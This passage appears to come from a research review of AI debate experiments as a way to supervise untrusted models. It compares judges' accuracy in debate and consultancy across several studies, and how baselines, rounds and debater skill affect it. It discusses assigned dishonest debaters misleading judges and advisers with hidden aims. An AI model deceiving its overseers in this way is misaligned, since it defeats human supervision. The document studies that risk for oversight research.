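The researchers' headline figure, a ten-point advantage for debate, compares judges' accuracy after the exchange. Judges in debate started 1.8 points ahead, so comparing the changes in accuracy reduces the advantage to 8.3 points. Among sceptics, the advantage was 4.7 points in final accuracy, which was not statistically significant, and only two points in the change.

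The consultants often changed judges' minds, whether they argued for the right answer or the wrong one. Judges who started with the wrong answer switched 75% of the time when the consultant argued for the right one, and judges who started with the right answer abandoned it 51% of the time when the consultant argued for the wrong one.

Judges' confidence was also more accurate after a debate, with a Brier score of 0.231 compared with 0.335 after a consultancy. Always saying 50% would score 0.25, so judges in debate did only slightly better than that, and judges in consultancy did worse.

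### People and little-known science

In the study by Carro and colleagues, copies of Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, used their existing knowledge to debate ten scientific and technological developments that few people have heard much about, such as mirror life and supersonic airliners. One debate was about whether US policy in the 1970s had restricted an existing market for supersonic flight or only supported exploratory research. Each debater spoke three times, in at most 100 words.

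The study had 507 human participants, but it divided them among five conditions, and each person judged only one exchange. The researchers chose participants so that about half started with a false belief about the general topic. Accuracy rose from 41.3% before a debate to 57.6% after it (p = 0.028, corrected for multiple tests). In consultancy, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

These percentages are consistent with 92 people in the debate condition, 38 of them right beforehand and 53 afterwards, and 80 people in consultancy. The groups are small, so the 16-point gain calls for some caution. The people who saw a debate happened to start well below 50%, and part of their improvement may be a return to a more typical level. Their accuracy afterwards has a 95% interval of about 48% to 68%, which includes the 50% expected from guessing. It was 8.9 points higher than accuracy after consultancy,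 but the interval for that difference runs from about −6 to 24 points.

In two other conditions, people judged a debate on their own and later discussed the question in groups. Before the discussion, their accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0% in one condition and from 50.5% to 54.3% in the other. Neither gain was significant after correction. The percentages fit groups of 127 and 105 people, so the three conditions together would have 324 people, whose accuracy rose from 48.5% to 58.6%. A gain of about ten points is probably a better estimate than 16, and with this many people the final accuracy is clearly above guessing.

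Judges could partly tell when they were right. In two of these conditions combined, people who were at least 85% confident after the debate were right 75% of the time, compared with about 61% for all judges.

The results for model judges were mixed. The table shows how often they were right when Carro and colleagues did not tell them to hold a particular belief.

| Judge | Before debate | After debate | p |
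|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% | 0.044 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | 0.16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% | 1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% | 0.068 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | < 0.01 |

The larger models already knew most of the answers, so the debaters had little to teach them and more opportunity to confuse them. This makes it hard to tell whether people judge debates better or simply had more to learn. Gemma 3 4B's accuracy dropped to the level of guessing, similar to what Kenton and colleagues found with the older Gemma 7B.

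Carro and colleagues also instructed the judges to hold a belief about the general topic, false in half the cases, which lowered their initial accuracy to 50–54%. Debate then raised accuracy by ten points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and seven for GPT-4o, while GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 hardly changed. Low initial accuracy is therefore not enough for debate to help. But a judge that keeps its false belief may be following its instructions rather than failing to recognize the better argument.

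### Reading a null result outside reading comprehension

Kenton and colleagues found little or no benefit from debate on other subjects when the judges were language models that could see all the evidence and the baseline was their own unaided answer. A null result like those of 2022 would therefore not be surprising under those conditions. With human judges, the evidence suggests a modest benefit. People gained about seven points on claims about COVID-19 and about ten on little-known science, while people who heard a single adviser did not improve. A study with 13 judges, like the two-turn study of October 2022, could easily miss gains of that size if the gains varied from person to person.

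A null result is weaker evidence against debate if the debaters could not have helped the judge. Elasky and colleagues recommend checking beforehand whether the critic is better than the judge at recognising correct answers and whether the judge will examine what the critic says. The 2022 studies probably meet the first condition, since people who had read the full stories did much better than the judges. It is less clear that they meet the second, at least in the April 2022 study, where judges spent very little extra time on the arguments.

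## What judges could read and what debate was compared with

In the 2022 QuALITY studies, judges could open the story, and the main comparison group also had the debaters' quotes. In the 2023 and 2024 studies, judges never saw the story, and the comparison group had a single adviser or no help. Either difference could make debate look more useful in the later studies, but the designs also differed in many other ways.

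### Four designs side by side

| | April 2022 | October 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What judges could read | Whole story for 90 seconds | Whole story for up to five minutes per judgement | Debaters' quotes only | Debaters' quotes only |
| Baseline | Story alone; story and quotes | Story and quotes | Consultancy | Consultancy; no help |
| Rounds | One | Two | Judge decided; 2.7 on average | Three |
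| Questions from the judge | No | No | Yes | In the interactive version only |
| Debaters | 14 freelance writers | April's arguments, with rebuttals by new freelancers | 19 people, mostly university debaters | GPT-4-Turbo with best-of-16 |
| Judges | 194 crowdworkers | Freelancers from the better half of a pilot group | The same 19 people | 21 trained crowdworkers; language models |
| Feedback to judges | After every question | After every question | After every debate, plus group sessions | None after training |
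| Choice of questions | Any with a tempting distractor | From the April set | Hard subset; all untimed readers right; more than a sentence or two of context needed | Hard subset; all untimed readers right and agreed the question was unambiguous |

Every row of the table changed between October 2022 and 2023, so comparing the results can't isolate a single cause.

In the 2024 study, Khan and colleagues gave judges no feedback after training, and judges asked no questions in the static debates, yet debate still beat consultancy. Neither such feedback nor questions from judges can therefore be essential to a positive result. Four differences still separate both null results from both positive ones: access to the story, the baseline, the number of rounds and the choice of QuALITY questions.

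The differences in question selection may have mattered, though Michael and colleagues called them minor. The later studies had fewer arguable questions, so the honest debater probably had a clearer case.

### How Michael and colleagues explained the difference

Michael and colleagues gave three reasons why debate might have worked for them and not in 2022.

Debaters in 2022 never had to defend their rebuttals. One difference in 2023 was that the judge could always ask for another round, so a debater who lied at any point risked exposure. This may have made the arguments more honest and given judges more reason to trust claims that survived. Judges in 2023 could also ask the debaters questions and get clarifications.

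The remaining reason was a stronger information gap between debaters and judges. Judges who can't open the story have to rely on the debate. Judges in 2022 could skim the story, and what they learned may have been more useful than anything the debaters told them, so they might have paid little attention to the arguments.

Michael and colleagues presented these reasons as suspicions and did not test them. They also warned that their absolute accuracies cannot be compared with those from 2022 because of the information gap and the choice of questions. A judge who scores 84% without the story has not necessarily done better than one who scores 78% with it.

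### Does hiding the story explain the change?

The April 2022 data partly support the idea that judges neglected the arguments. Adding arguments to the quotes increased the median judging time by only three seconds, and judges who said they read the arguments were no more accurate than those who ignored them.

Michael and colleagues suggested that quotes and arguments together might have given judges little more information than skimming would. This fits the results for quotes less well, because in the April study quotes raised accuracy by 4 to 10 percentage points over the story alone, so judges evidently used what the debaters had selected. Michael and colleagues also wrote that judges in both 2022 studies had 90 seconds of access to the story, although judges in the October study had up to five minutes for each judgement.

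Hiding the story from judges probably lowers their accuracy in debate while making debate look more valuable compared with no help. Judges can work out less for themselves, which leaves debate more room to help. Unaided judges in 2024 were right 60% of the time, while April's judges scored between 63% and 70% with the story alone. But judges who can't see the story also can't check quotes in context. An April judge could have settled the 2024 debate about Paul in Tangier by clicking on the quotes and reading the next lines.

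The comparison with consultancy needs a different explanation, because neither group of judges could read the story. Most of the wrong verdicts in consultancy involved a dishonest consultant who withheld the decisive passage, which a judge with a search box could sometimes have found. Letting judges read the story would probably help them more in consultancy than in debate, and so narrow the gap between the two. Elasky and colleagues drew a similar conclusion from the published results, noting that debate's advantage weakens when judges can see the passage, which suggests that some of the gain comes from retrieving evidence rather than from better checking.

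Michael and colleagues also argued that hiding information from the judge is closer to the real problem, in which a judge supervises systems that know far more. This is true of knowledge that a supervisor has no way to look up. The 2022 studies are a better model of reviewing a large computer program or a scientific claim, where the reviewer can usually inspect the evidence, but not all of it in the time available.

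### A pilot that hid the story

The best test would give the same judges debates first without access to the story and then with it. Parrish and colleagues came close to this in the pilot for their October 2022 study.

The 32 pilot judges first saw either quotes alone or quotes with arguments, and answered without access to the story. They answered again after seeing the second set of quotes, with or without the rebuttals. They could then read the story for up to five minutes before answering a third time. The first two answers could have shown whether arguments help people who have the quotes but can't read the story.

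Parrish and colleagues reported how long the pilot judges took, but not how often they were right. Their paper doesn't mention releasing the pilot data, whereas the April paper came with a public dataset that included the judges' results. The times show that judges used the story. Those who went on to the main study spent a median of 73 seconds on the first answer and 56 on the second, then another 117 seconds once the story was open.

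Even with the accuracies, the pilot would have been an imperfect test of debate with a hidden story. The rebuttal writers' bonuses depended on the third answer, so they had a reason to persuade people who could check the text. An argument for someone who will never see the story might need to explain more and quote differently.

### An unreliable assistant and an open story

A month after the two-turn study, an experiment at Anthropic showed that people can benefit greatly from help even when they can read the story themselves. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) gave people five minutes to answer each QuALITY question and showed them all four answer options. For 100 questions, people could chat with an AI assistant that had the story in its context. For another 100, they worked alone.

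| Who answered | Accuracy (guessing gives 25%) |
|---|---|
| People alone | 48.6% |
| Assistant alone, answering directly | 59.2% |
| Assistant alone, with the best of 20 chains of reasoning | 66.9% |
| People with the assistant | 76.8% |
| Weighted vote of the people with the assistant | 86.0% |

People using the assistant were more accurate than either they or the assistant had been alone. They mostly used it to find evidence. One participant's most reliable method was to ask a question and then request a quote containing the answer. Even when the assistant only paraphrased, it often mentioned a name or object that the participant could search for. It was less useful for questions of interpretation, where it tended to invent details or rely on weak hints.

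The figures come from only four people. Bowman and colleagues left out a fifth, who scored 89% alone, because the experiment was meant for people who needed help. With that person included, unaided accuracy would be about 57%. Even if the assistant had made no difference to the fifth person, the average gain would still be about 23 points. Participants did the assisted questions first, so they had more practice by the time they worked alone, which favored the unaided scores. But they were also told the right answer after every question, which helped them learn when to trust the assistant. A supervisor who doesn't know the answers would not have this feedback.

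Access to the story under a time limit therefore can't explain the 2022 null results on its own. But the comparison here was with the story alone, and April's judges also did better with quotes than with the story alone. Both experiments show that help in finding passages makes hurried readers more accurate. The gain was larger with the assistant, perhaps because four options left more room for improvement and people could ask for the evidence they wanted.

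The assistant was also not told to mislead anyone, though it did make mistakes. In a debate, one side has to argue for the wrong answer, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether arguments help when half of them are deceptive.

### The same debates against different baselines

Parrish and colleagues mainly measured whether arguments help a judge who already has the story and the quotes. The later researchers measured whether two opposing debaters help a judge more than one adviser or none. These are different questions, so a null result on the first doesn't contradict a positive result on the second.

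The table below shows how each study's result might have looked with another study's baseline. Each cell gives accuracy in debate minus accuracy in the comparison group, in percentage points. Bold figures are comparisons a study actually made.

| Accuracy in debate | April 2022: story and quotes (73%) | October 2022: story and quotes (81%) | 2023: consultancy (74%) | 2024: consultancy (78%) | 2024: no help (60%) |
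|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2022 (72%) | **−2** | −9 | −2 | −6 | +12 |
| October 2022 (78%) | +4 | **−3** | +4 | 0 | +18 |
| 2023 (84%) | +11 | +3 | **+10** | +6 | +24 |
| 2024 (88%) | +15 | +7 | +14 | **+10** | **+28** |

The April figures cover the questions that met both criteria for a distractor. The October figures are for second judgements under the simple payment scheme, without abstentions.

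Debate accuracy was about seven points higher in 2023 than in October 2022 under the simple scheme, but only one or two points higher under the stricter scheme, where October's judges with arguments reached 83%. The comparison group did better in October, with 81% to 83% accuracy against 74% in 2023. Measured against October's comparison group, the ten-point gain of 2023 would have been about three points. That is too small for 154 debates to detect, since the 95% interval around their 84% accuracy runs from about 79% to 90%. October's debates would have shown a small gain over the 2023 comparison group.

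The baseline probably doesn't explain the whole difference, though. The 2023 and 2024 debates come out ahead in every column, while the April debates beat only the judges with no help. April's judges had 90 seconds and one argument per side, so their debates may have been less useful.

These comparisons are only suggestive because they go against the warning from Michael and colleagues. Each study had different judges, questions, pay and time limits. October's judges could also abstain, and leaving out their abstentions probably inflates their accuracy. Most importantly, using a baseline from another study leaves the other differences in design in place. The 2022 debate judges had the story and would probably have scored lower without it, so comparing their results with consultancy and no help is too generous to debate. Conversely, if the 2024 judges had received the story and the debaters'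 quotes, they might have scored well above 81%, because their questions had clearer answers. The only reliable way to compare baselines is to run them together on the same questions.

### Quotes without arguments

Khan and colleagues ran something close to the 2022 baseline, but only with a language model as judge. GPT-4-Turbo judged three versions of the debates and consultancies: one where the debaters or consultant could only quote the story, one where they could only argue without quotes, and the usual one, where they could do both.

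The judge was least accurate with arguments alone, because nothing stopped the dishonest side from making things up. It was most accurate with quotes alone, much more so than with quotes and arguments together. Khan and colleagues concluded that any free text makes the side with the wrong answer more persuasive. They kept the arguments in their main experiment because this format was more natural for human judges and closer to how people use language models.

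The order is the same as in April 2022, when people were slightly more accurate with the story and quotes than when they also had arguments. April's difference was small enough to be luck, but a similar pattern with a different kind of judge and a hidden story makes it more credible. The best-known positive study therefore contains a result much like the 2022 ones. If Khan and colleagues had used quotes as the baseline for their model judge, they would have reported that arguments lowered its accuracy.

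The quotes-only results do not show that debate fails. When two opponents choose quotes to support opposite answers, the judge receives evidence that neither side would have supplied alone. If choosing evidence counts as debate, as it did in the 2018 digit experiment, these results support debate and count only against the prose that usually accompanies the quotes.

It is unclear whether human judges would also do better without the prose. In 2024 people judged debates far more accurately than GPT-4-Turbo did, so they may be better at ignoring misleading arguments and using good ones. Some quotes also need an explanation. For example, the quote about isotopes in the debate about Teena came from a conversation after the hike.

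Judges' own accounts of their methods suggest the opposite. Most of those surveyed in 2024 said they relied mainly on quotes. Many of the October 2022 pilot judges also said they used quotes, often to rule out an answer, and several admitted choosing whichever option had the more detailed case. But more quoting alone does not make judges more accurate. In 2023, judges in consultancy saw more of the story than judges in debate and were still less accurate, presumably because a dishonest consultant chose what they saw.

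Neither Khan and colleagues nor Michael and colleagues gave human judges the quotes without the arguments. A follow-up could show new judges only the quotes from existing debates, such as those Michael and colleagues have released as a dataset. Debaters would still have picked these quotes to accompany an argument, but the result would show whether the 2022 finding holds when the debaters are skilled and the story is hidden from the judges.

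### Is consultancy a fair baseline?

Khan and colleagues recommended consultancy as the baseline when only the debaters can read the text, and the judge's unaided accuracy when the debaters' only advantage is greater ability. The argument for consultancy is that it differs from debate mainly in having no opponent. In both, the judge does not have the story, starts from even odds and can read the same amount of text per round, so any difference in accuracy should come from the opponent.

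The argument against using consultancy as the comparison for debate is that nobody would choose to consult an adviser who argues for an answer picked by coin toss. Elasky and colleagues pointed out that consultancy can be artificially weak when the consultant must defend an answer it would not endorse.

In the 2023 results, judges' accuracy with a consultant depends heavily on how often the consultant is dishonest. Judges were right about 88% of the time with honest consultants and 60% of the time with dishonest ones. If d is the share of dishonest consultants, overall accuracy is 0.88 − 0.28d. At d = 0.5 this gives the observed 74%. It reaches debate's 84.4% when d is about 0.13, so on these figures debate would have no advantage over a consultant who argued for the wrong answer one time in eight. Judges who knew that their consultant was usually honest would also become more trusting, so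 the true break-even point could be higher or lower.

At that rate, however, a judge could accept every answer without reading anything and be right 87% of the time. One of the researchers behind the debate experiments used the same reasoning to defend the even split in a reply to Roger's *Open consultancy* (2024). If an adviser is right 90% of the time, people can get 90% accuracy by deferring to it, so that accuracy doesn't show how well they supervise it. Even odds make differences between supervision methods easier to detect. The researcher, speaking only personally, added that they had not intended consultancy with an even split as a practical way to answer questions.

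Roger proposed a stronger baseline in which the adviser chooses which answer to defend. In training, the adviser earns more reward when the judge thinks its answer is more likely to be right. After training, the adviser's choice is the final answer, and the judge gives no verdict. If true answers are usually easier to defend, even an adviser with hidden aims has to choose the true answer to earn the most reward.

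Roger also described a simple model in which this method beats debate. In the model, arguments for true answers score 55 for persuasiveness on average and arguments for false ones score 50, but individual scores vary unpredictably with a standard deviation of 20. A judge who compares one argument from each side will pick the true answer about 57% of the time. The adviser can't predict the variation either, so its best policy is to always defend the true answer, which makes its choice right 100% of the time.

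The model assumes that seeing the opposing argument doesn't change how persuasive an argument is, which Roger acknowledged was unrealistic. Another commenter objected that this assumption leaves out the main benefit of debate. A non-expert might find an argument that the square root of 3 is rational as convincing as one that it is irrational, but could tell which was wrong when the two were side by side. If false answers are as persuasive as true ones on their own, an adviser trying to mislead can succeed every time. Roger agreed that open consultancy would probably work less well than debate with very capable systems, but thought only experiments could show when this would start to matter.

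The two sides were partly answering different questions. Ordinary consultancy is a fair baseline for testing whether an opponent helps the judge, and Roger accepted it as a "debugging baseline" for that purpose. But it is too weak a baseline to show that debate is the best available way to get answers from an untrusted system. The researcher who defended it suggested that open consultancy should be compared with a debate in which trained debaters also choose their answers.

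Roger gave a 70% chance that open consultancy, with a trained adviser, would beat both ordinary consultancy and debate on QuALITY. Kenton and colleagues provide the closest evidence. They also let advisers choose their side, and found that judges accepted wrong answers less often in debate than in consultancy. But their advisers were not trained to persuade the judge, and the judge still made the final decision, so Roger's prediction remains untested.

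## Whether more rounds and judges' questions explain the change

Michael and colleagues suspected that open-ended debates and judges' questions helped to produce the positive result of 2023. Their explanation combines three ideas:

- **Exposure:** an opponent's rebuttal shows the judge that a claim is false or a quote misleading.
- **Deterrence:** a debater who expects a reply has less reason to lie.
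- **Direction:** questions lead debaters to spend their words on what the judge doubts.

Further rounds must take place to expose a misleading argument, but the mere possibility of them can deter a debater from making one. The 2023 debates lasted 2.7 rounds on average, not much longer than the two rounds of October 2022. If length explains the change, the lack of a fixed end may therefore have mattered more than the extra text.

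An invented example shows how deterrence could work. In 2023 a debater's score was the base-2 logarithm of the judge's final probability for the debater's answer. Suppose the judge would give a wrong answer 30% if its debater made only true claims, 50% if the debater told a lie that went unrefuted, and 5% if the opponent refuted the lie. The scores would be −1.74, −1 and −4.32, so lying would raise the debater's expected score only if the chance of refutation were below about 22%. That chance is zero in a final round that both sides know to be final.

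Exposure and deterrence fail if the opponent can't find the flaw. Michael and colleagues recall earlier debates about physics puzzles at OpenAI, in which a dishonest debater could build a long argument that both sides knew was wrong, but neither could confidently say which step was at fault. More rounds would not obviously help in such cases. Such arguments were not a significant problem in the debates about stories, where the opponent could usually point to a passage.

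### Silent judges and early endings

The best direct evidence that judges' questions help comes from the pilots for the 2023 study, in which the judges stayed silent. As a result, the debaters repeated themselves, and judges sometimes misunderstood something basic that nobody thought to explain. These debates ended only when both debaters agreed to stop, but honest debaters often agreed too soon. Michael and colleagues attributed this to the "curse of knowledge", the difficulty of imagining what someone who hasn't read the story would find convincing.

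These are impressions, without accuracy figures to support them. The final rules also made two changes at once, letting the judge ask questions and decide when the debate ended. Some debates still ended too early. In about eight of the 24 wrong verdicts in the main study, the judge stopped after one round or immediately after changing sides.

If another round had corrected all eight, accuracy would have risen from 84% to 90%. That is the most another round could have added, and the real gain would probably have been smaller. Judges can also switch from the right answer to the wrong one in another round. Nobody has reported how many right verdicts came after a single round, so it is unclear whether stopping early was riskier than going on. Judges may have stopped early mostly on easy questions.

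In the Cool War debate, the answers to two questions clearly helped change the judge's mind. But the researchers chose that transcript because debate had succeeded, so it can't show how often answers have this effect.

Another limitation of the 2023 comparison as evidence for this explanation is that judges in consultancy could also ask questions and continue for as long as they liked, and they went on for longer. Michael and colleagues noted that questions make consultancy a stronger baseline. Of the three ideas, only exposure by an opponent is specific to debate. Judges' questions and the lack of a fixed length may have raised accuracy in debate, but they can't easily explain why debate beat consultancy by ten points.

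The new rules were not enough by themselves to produce a positive result. When GPT-4 debated under them, the debates averaged 3.8 rounds and judges were right 78% of the time, compared with 80% in consultancies with GPT-4.

### From one round to six

Khan and colleagues directly tested the effect of the number of rounds. GPT-4-Turbo debated 400 QuALITY questions for up to six rounds, and several models judged the debates without seeing the stories. Accuracy was highest after one or two rounds. In longer debates, GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy as a judge stayed about the same, but GPT-3.5 became significantly less accurate after the second round.

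Longer exchanges helped the judge model in consultancy. It asked more questions and became less likely to side with the consultant, whether the consultant was right or wrong. For model judges, extra rounds therefore narrowed debate's lead over consultancy, which is the opposite of what we would expect if more rounds and questions explained the later positive results.

Both debaters write the first round at the same time, so it contains no rebuttals. If judges do as well after one round as after three, they gain little from the rebuttals. Khan and colleagues inferred that the dishonest side became more persuasive to model judges as debates went on, and thought that better quotes from the honest side would reduce the problem.

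Another of their measurements suggests that extra rounds do help the honest side. To choose among 16 drafts of each argument, a copy of GPT-4-Turbo estimated how likely a judge would be to side with the debater after reading each draft. These estimates fell from round to round for the dishonest side and rose for the honest side, as one would expect if rebuttals expose lies. The two findings may be compatible, since a judge could become surer of correct verdicts without correcting the wrong ones. The estimates also paired each draft with a stock reply in which the opponent merely asserts that its own answer is better, so they don't measure how persuasive a lie remains against a real reply in the same round.

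Kenton and colleagues shortened their debates and consultancies from three rounds to one, across all nine question sets, and found no significant effect. They suggested that on QuALITY the opening statements may already settle the question, so debaters would gain nothing by pointing out an opponent's mistakes. This fits the analogy in the 2018 proposal, where extra turns matter because some problems are too deep for one statement to settle, unlike a question that one good quote can answer.

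The comparison could have missed a small benefit from extra rounds. The three sets with a hidden text together contain 384 questions. If accuracy was around 75%, the standard error of the difference between one round and three was about three percentage points, or somewhat less because both used the same questions. The researchers also called the result only a mildly negative sign for debate, since models trained to debate might learn to use later rounds better.

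The same group compared simultaneous with sequential turns. In sequential debates, the second speaker sees the first speaker's argument before replying and has a last word that nobody can answer. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the two formats, but the last word could still affect individual debates. If it helps whoever speaks second, it helps the honest debater in about half of the debates and the dishonest one in the rest, so the effects could cancel out on average.

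### Debates with no replies at all

The *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* used a single round, with one argument per side. Radhakrishnan chose this format because, in earlier attempts at Anthropic, models had failed to engage with their opponents and were not coherent enough to debate over several rounds. With only one round, debaters could answer only the objections they expected.

In one published example, a character called Dan steers a flying machine for a companion who wants to buy time machines. The question is where Dan takes him, with a prison as the right answer and a time machine factory as the distractor. The debater defending the prison answer brought up the evidence for the factory and argued that Dan had only pretended the factory existed. A debater can therefore offer a rebuttal of sorts without any exchange, if it guesses what the opponent will write.

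Radhakrishnan used reinforcement learning to train the debater on 1,586 questions. After each debate, the argument for the answer the judge model preferred earned a reward, and the other argument earned an equal penalty. The judge model was trained alongside the debater to predict the right answers. A "blind" judge, which saw only the question and the two options, went through the same training. The table shows accuracy on 500 other questions.

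| Training step | Judge with one argument per side | Blind judge | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73.1% | 67.2% | 5.9 |
| 25 | 74.7% | 66.0% | 8.7 |
| 50 | 77.7% | 67.0% | 10.7 |

The figures in each row pool results from debaters at different stages of training, so the rise from 73.1% to 77.7% mainly reflects better judging. The blind judge did not improve, so the other judge had not simply learned to guess from the wording of the options.

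These debates resemble those of April 2022, with two independent arguments and no replies, but here they helped the judge. The lack of replies therefore can't be enough on its own to produce a null result. The studies also differ in other ways. The judge here was a model, it could not open the story, and debate was compared with no help at all. Debaters could also quote as much as they liked. No condition showed the judge only the quotes, so the gain may have come mostly from the evidence and not from the arguments, as Parrish and colleagues found with people.

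In later experiments with models, replies also added little. Arnesen, Rein and Michael found that the judge got most of the benefit of a debate from two advisers who never saw each other's speeches. Elasky and colleagues found that nearly all of the gain on code and logic problems came from the critic's first statement, although that statement was itself a reply to the proposer's solution.

### Questions from human judges

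The 2024 study tested whether letting human judges interact with the debaters improved their accuracy. The judges were right equally often whether they read a finished debate or could comment after each of the first two rounds. Khan and colleagues found this surprising, because a judge who can comment should be able to steer the debate towards whatever is still unclear.

Each version accounted for roughly a quarter of the 953 judgements, or about 240. With accuracy at 88%, the standard error of the difference is

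√(2 × 0.88 × 0.12 / 240) ≈ 0.030,

or three points. The data are therefore compatible with a gain or a loss of up to about six points from questions. A large benefit is unlikely in this setting, but a modest one remains possible.

Models may also be poor at answering judges' questions. While developing the procedure, Khan and colleagues noticed that their debaters sometimes failed to engage with the judge. The university debaters of 2023 probably made better use of questions. Human judges also could not extend the 2024 debates, so a question asked after the second round got one answer and no follow-up.

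Questions from model judges reduced accuracy. On the set of 400 questions, every judge model was less accurate when GPT-4-Turbo questioned the debaters between rounds than when the debates ran without interruption. Kenton and colleagues left interactive debate out of their study because of these results.

People seem to pay attention to later rounds. In a survey of 16 of the 2024 judges, none said that they usually decided after the first round, and seven said that more than three rounds would be useful. This is weak evidence, since people often can't tell what changed their minds. But later rounds might still help people, even though they didn't help the model judges. Longer debates made the weakest model less accurate and left the strongest, GPT-4-Turbo, about as accurate as before, but people judged the 2024 debates better than any of the models did.

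### The missing comparison

The tests cover some parts of the explanation much better than others.

| What might help | Tests with model judges | Tests with human judges |
|---|---|---|
| More rounds | Up to six rounds on QuALITY, and one against three on nine question sets: no gain | Rebuttals added in October 2022, with the story open: almost no effect |
| Questions from the judge | Lower accuracy | No difference, with model debaters and three rounds |
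| The prospect of another round | None | None |

Nobody has compared open-ended debates with fixed-length ones using human judges and human debaters. That comparison would test deterrence, and the experiments with models are a poor substitute. In the tests that varied the number of rounds, the models were just following instructions, with no reward for winning and no penalty if an opponent caught them in a lie.

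The prompt that Kenton and colleagues printed for debates with a hidden text includes the line "more debate rounds will follow". They do not report removing it for one-round debates. If it stayed in, debaters expected a reply in both one-round and longer debates, so the experiment measured the value of reading more rounds but not the effect of expecting a reply.

An experiment with people could separate the two effects by telling some pairs of debaters that the debate will end after two rounds and telling others that the judge may continue. If judges were more accurate after the same two rounds in the second group, the prospect of more rounds would by itself have improved the arguments. A cheaper study could have new judges read the first round, the first two, or the whole of an existing debate from 2023 or 2024. This would show how much people gain from later rounds when they can't see the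 story.

### How much this can explain

In the 2024 study, debate helped people who only read finished transcripts of exactly three rounds. This rules out the strongest version of the explanation, since debate can help without judges' questions or an open-ended number of rounds.

A narrower explanation remains, which is that people may need to see a claim attacked and then defended before they can judge it. Debaters could answer rebuttals in both positive studies but in neither of the 2022 studies. In the October 2022 study, a false rebuttal went unanswered, and judges had to check it against the story themselves. The tests with model judges count against this explanation, but no study has tested it with human judges.

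Rounds and questions together probably account for a few points of the change at most. Single-round debates already help model judges when the story is hidden from them, and the best estimate is that questions give human judges no benefit, give or take six points. Deterrence could add something in debates between people who care about winning, but the size of that effect is unknown.

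## Whether more skilled debaters explain the change

The 2022 studies used freelance writers, while the 2023 study mostly used university debaters. In 2024, a model chose the most persuasive of 16 drafts for every speech. If lying is harder than refuting a lie, skill should help the honest debater more than the dishonest one, and judges should become more accurate as debaters improve. In that case, the 2022 studies might have missed a benefit of debate because their debaters were less skilled than the later ones.

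### How good the 2022 writers were

For the April study, Parrish and colleagues received 112 applications and invited 26 people to a paid trial. The 24 who completed it each read a new story and wrote ten arguments. Two of the researchers graded every submission, partly on how convincing the arguments and how useful the quotes were, and the team hired the best 14.

For the October paper, 14 freelancers completed a trial of 15 counter-arguments each. Parrish and colleagues hired ten of them according to one part of the paper and twelve according to another. Most had writing experience, often with a degree in a subject such as English. The advertisement asked about persuasive writing, but the paper doesn't mention experience in competitive debate.

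Four of the researchers later rated all the arguments and counter-arguments for four stories, on a scale from 1 to 10. Two people rated each question after reading the whole story.

| Text | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Original argument for the right answer | 7.5 |
| Original argument for the wrong answer | 7.2 |
| Counter-argument supporting the right answer | 7.9 |
| Counter-argument supporting the wrong answer | 7.1 |

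The original arguments came from the April study, so the ratings cover the writing in both studies. These ratings, and the finding that 85% to 90% of the counter-arguments clearly responded to their targets, make it unlikely that the 2022 arguments were simply poor.

A writer could score well and still argue less effectively than an experienced debater, because raters gave a high score when they could not think of a much better argument. The raters had also designed the study, and they judged whether writers had made the best effort they reasonably could within the task's limits.

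Those limits were tight. Parrish and colleagues estimated that a writer needed about an hour per story, for an average of 14 arguments. If reading took 20 minutes, that left less than three minutes per argument to choose quotes and write. Haste may explain, as much as any lack of talent, why the writer defending Si Pond's humility missed the best evidence for it.

Judges did not find the university debaters of 2023 outstanding either. On a five-point scale, the debaters averaged 2.5 both for how well they engaged with their opponents and for the quality of their evidence. The two groups' ratings measure different things, so they can't be used to tell how far apart the groups were in skill.

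### GPT-4 under the 2023 rules

The best evidence within a single study comes from Michael and colleagues, who also ran debates and consultancies with GPT-4 in place of the human debaters and consultants. They kept human judges and used similar rules.

| | Human debate | GPT-4 debate | Human consultancy | GPT-4 consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of exchanges | 154 | 87 | 96 | 76 |
| Judge accuracy | 84% | 78% | 74% | 80% |
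| New quoted text per round, in characters | 362 | 127 | 402 | 169 |
| Share of quoted text that repeated earlier quotes | 3% | 35% | 2% | 26% |

With GPT-4, debate had no advantage over consultancy. The model rarely offered new evidence, and judges said it was hard to get it to give more quotes. Multiplying the averages gives about 480 characters of new quotes per GPT-4 debate, half as much as in a human debate, although the GPT-4 debates lasted longer. Judges rated GPT-4 much lower than human debaters for engaging with its opponent, at 1.6 out of 5.

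GPT-4 was also bad at defending wrong answers. Judges were right 60% of the time when a human consultant defended the wrong answer, and 87% of the time when GPT-4 did. When GPT-4 defended the right answer, they were right 74% of the time. Michael and colleagues suggested that judges can tell from a clumsy lie which side the consultant is on, whereas an honest consultant never gives them as clear a sign. They thought GPT-4's training to be helpful and honest might be partly responsible, and acknowledged that better prompts might have produced better debaters.

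Replacing GPT-4 with people raised accuracy by about six points in debate and lowered it by about six in consultancy. Only the rise in debate is relevant to the 2022 studies, because they had no consultancy baseline that skilled liars could lower.

The experiments are also too small to show whether more skilled debaters explain the change. With GPT-4, debate trailed by two points, but the 95% interval runs from about 15 points behind to about 10 ahead. Debate's lead was 12.6 points larger with people than with GPT-4, with an interval from about −4 to 29 points. The six-point rise in debate accuracy has an interval from −4 to 17. Michael and colleagues added GPT-4 only in July 2023, so practice and changes in the mix of judges could also have affected the comparison.

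Between the 2023 experiment with GPT-4 and the 2024 experiment with GPT-4-Turbo, human judges' accuracy rose from 78% to 88% in debate but went from 80% to 78% in consultancy. Better arguments may well have contributed to the rise in debate, since the newer model chose among 16 drafts and had more carefully developed instructions. However, the judges, questions and rules also changed.

### Measuring persuasiveness in 2024

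Khan and colleagues tested the effect of skill more directly, with language models as judges. They created 20 debaters from four models by varying how each one prepared its arguments. Some used best-of-N with different numbers of drafts, and some used critique and refinement, in which a model criticised a draft and the debater rewrote it. Best-of-N worked better, but GPT-4-Turbo did not improve beyond 16 drafts.

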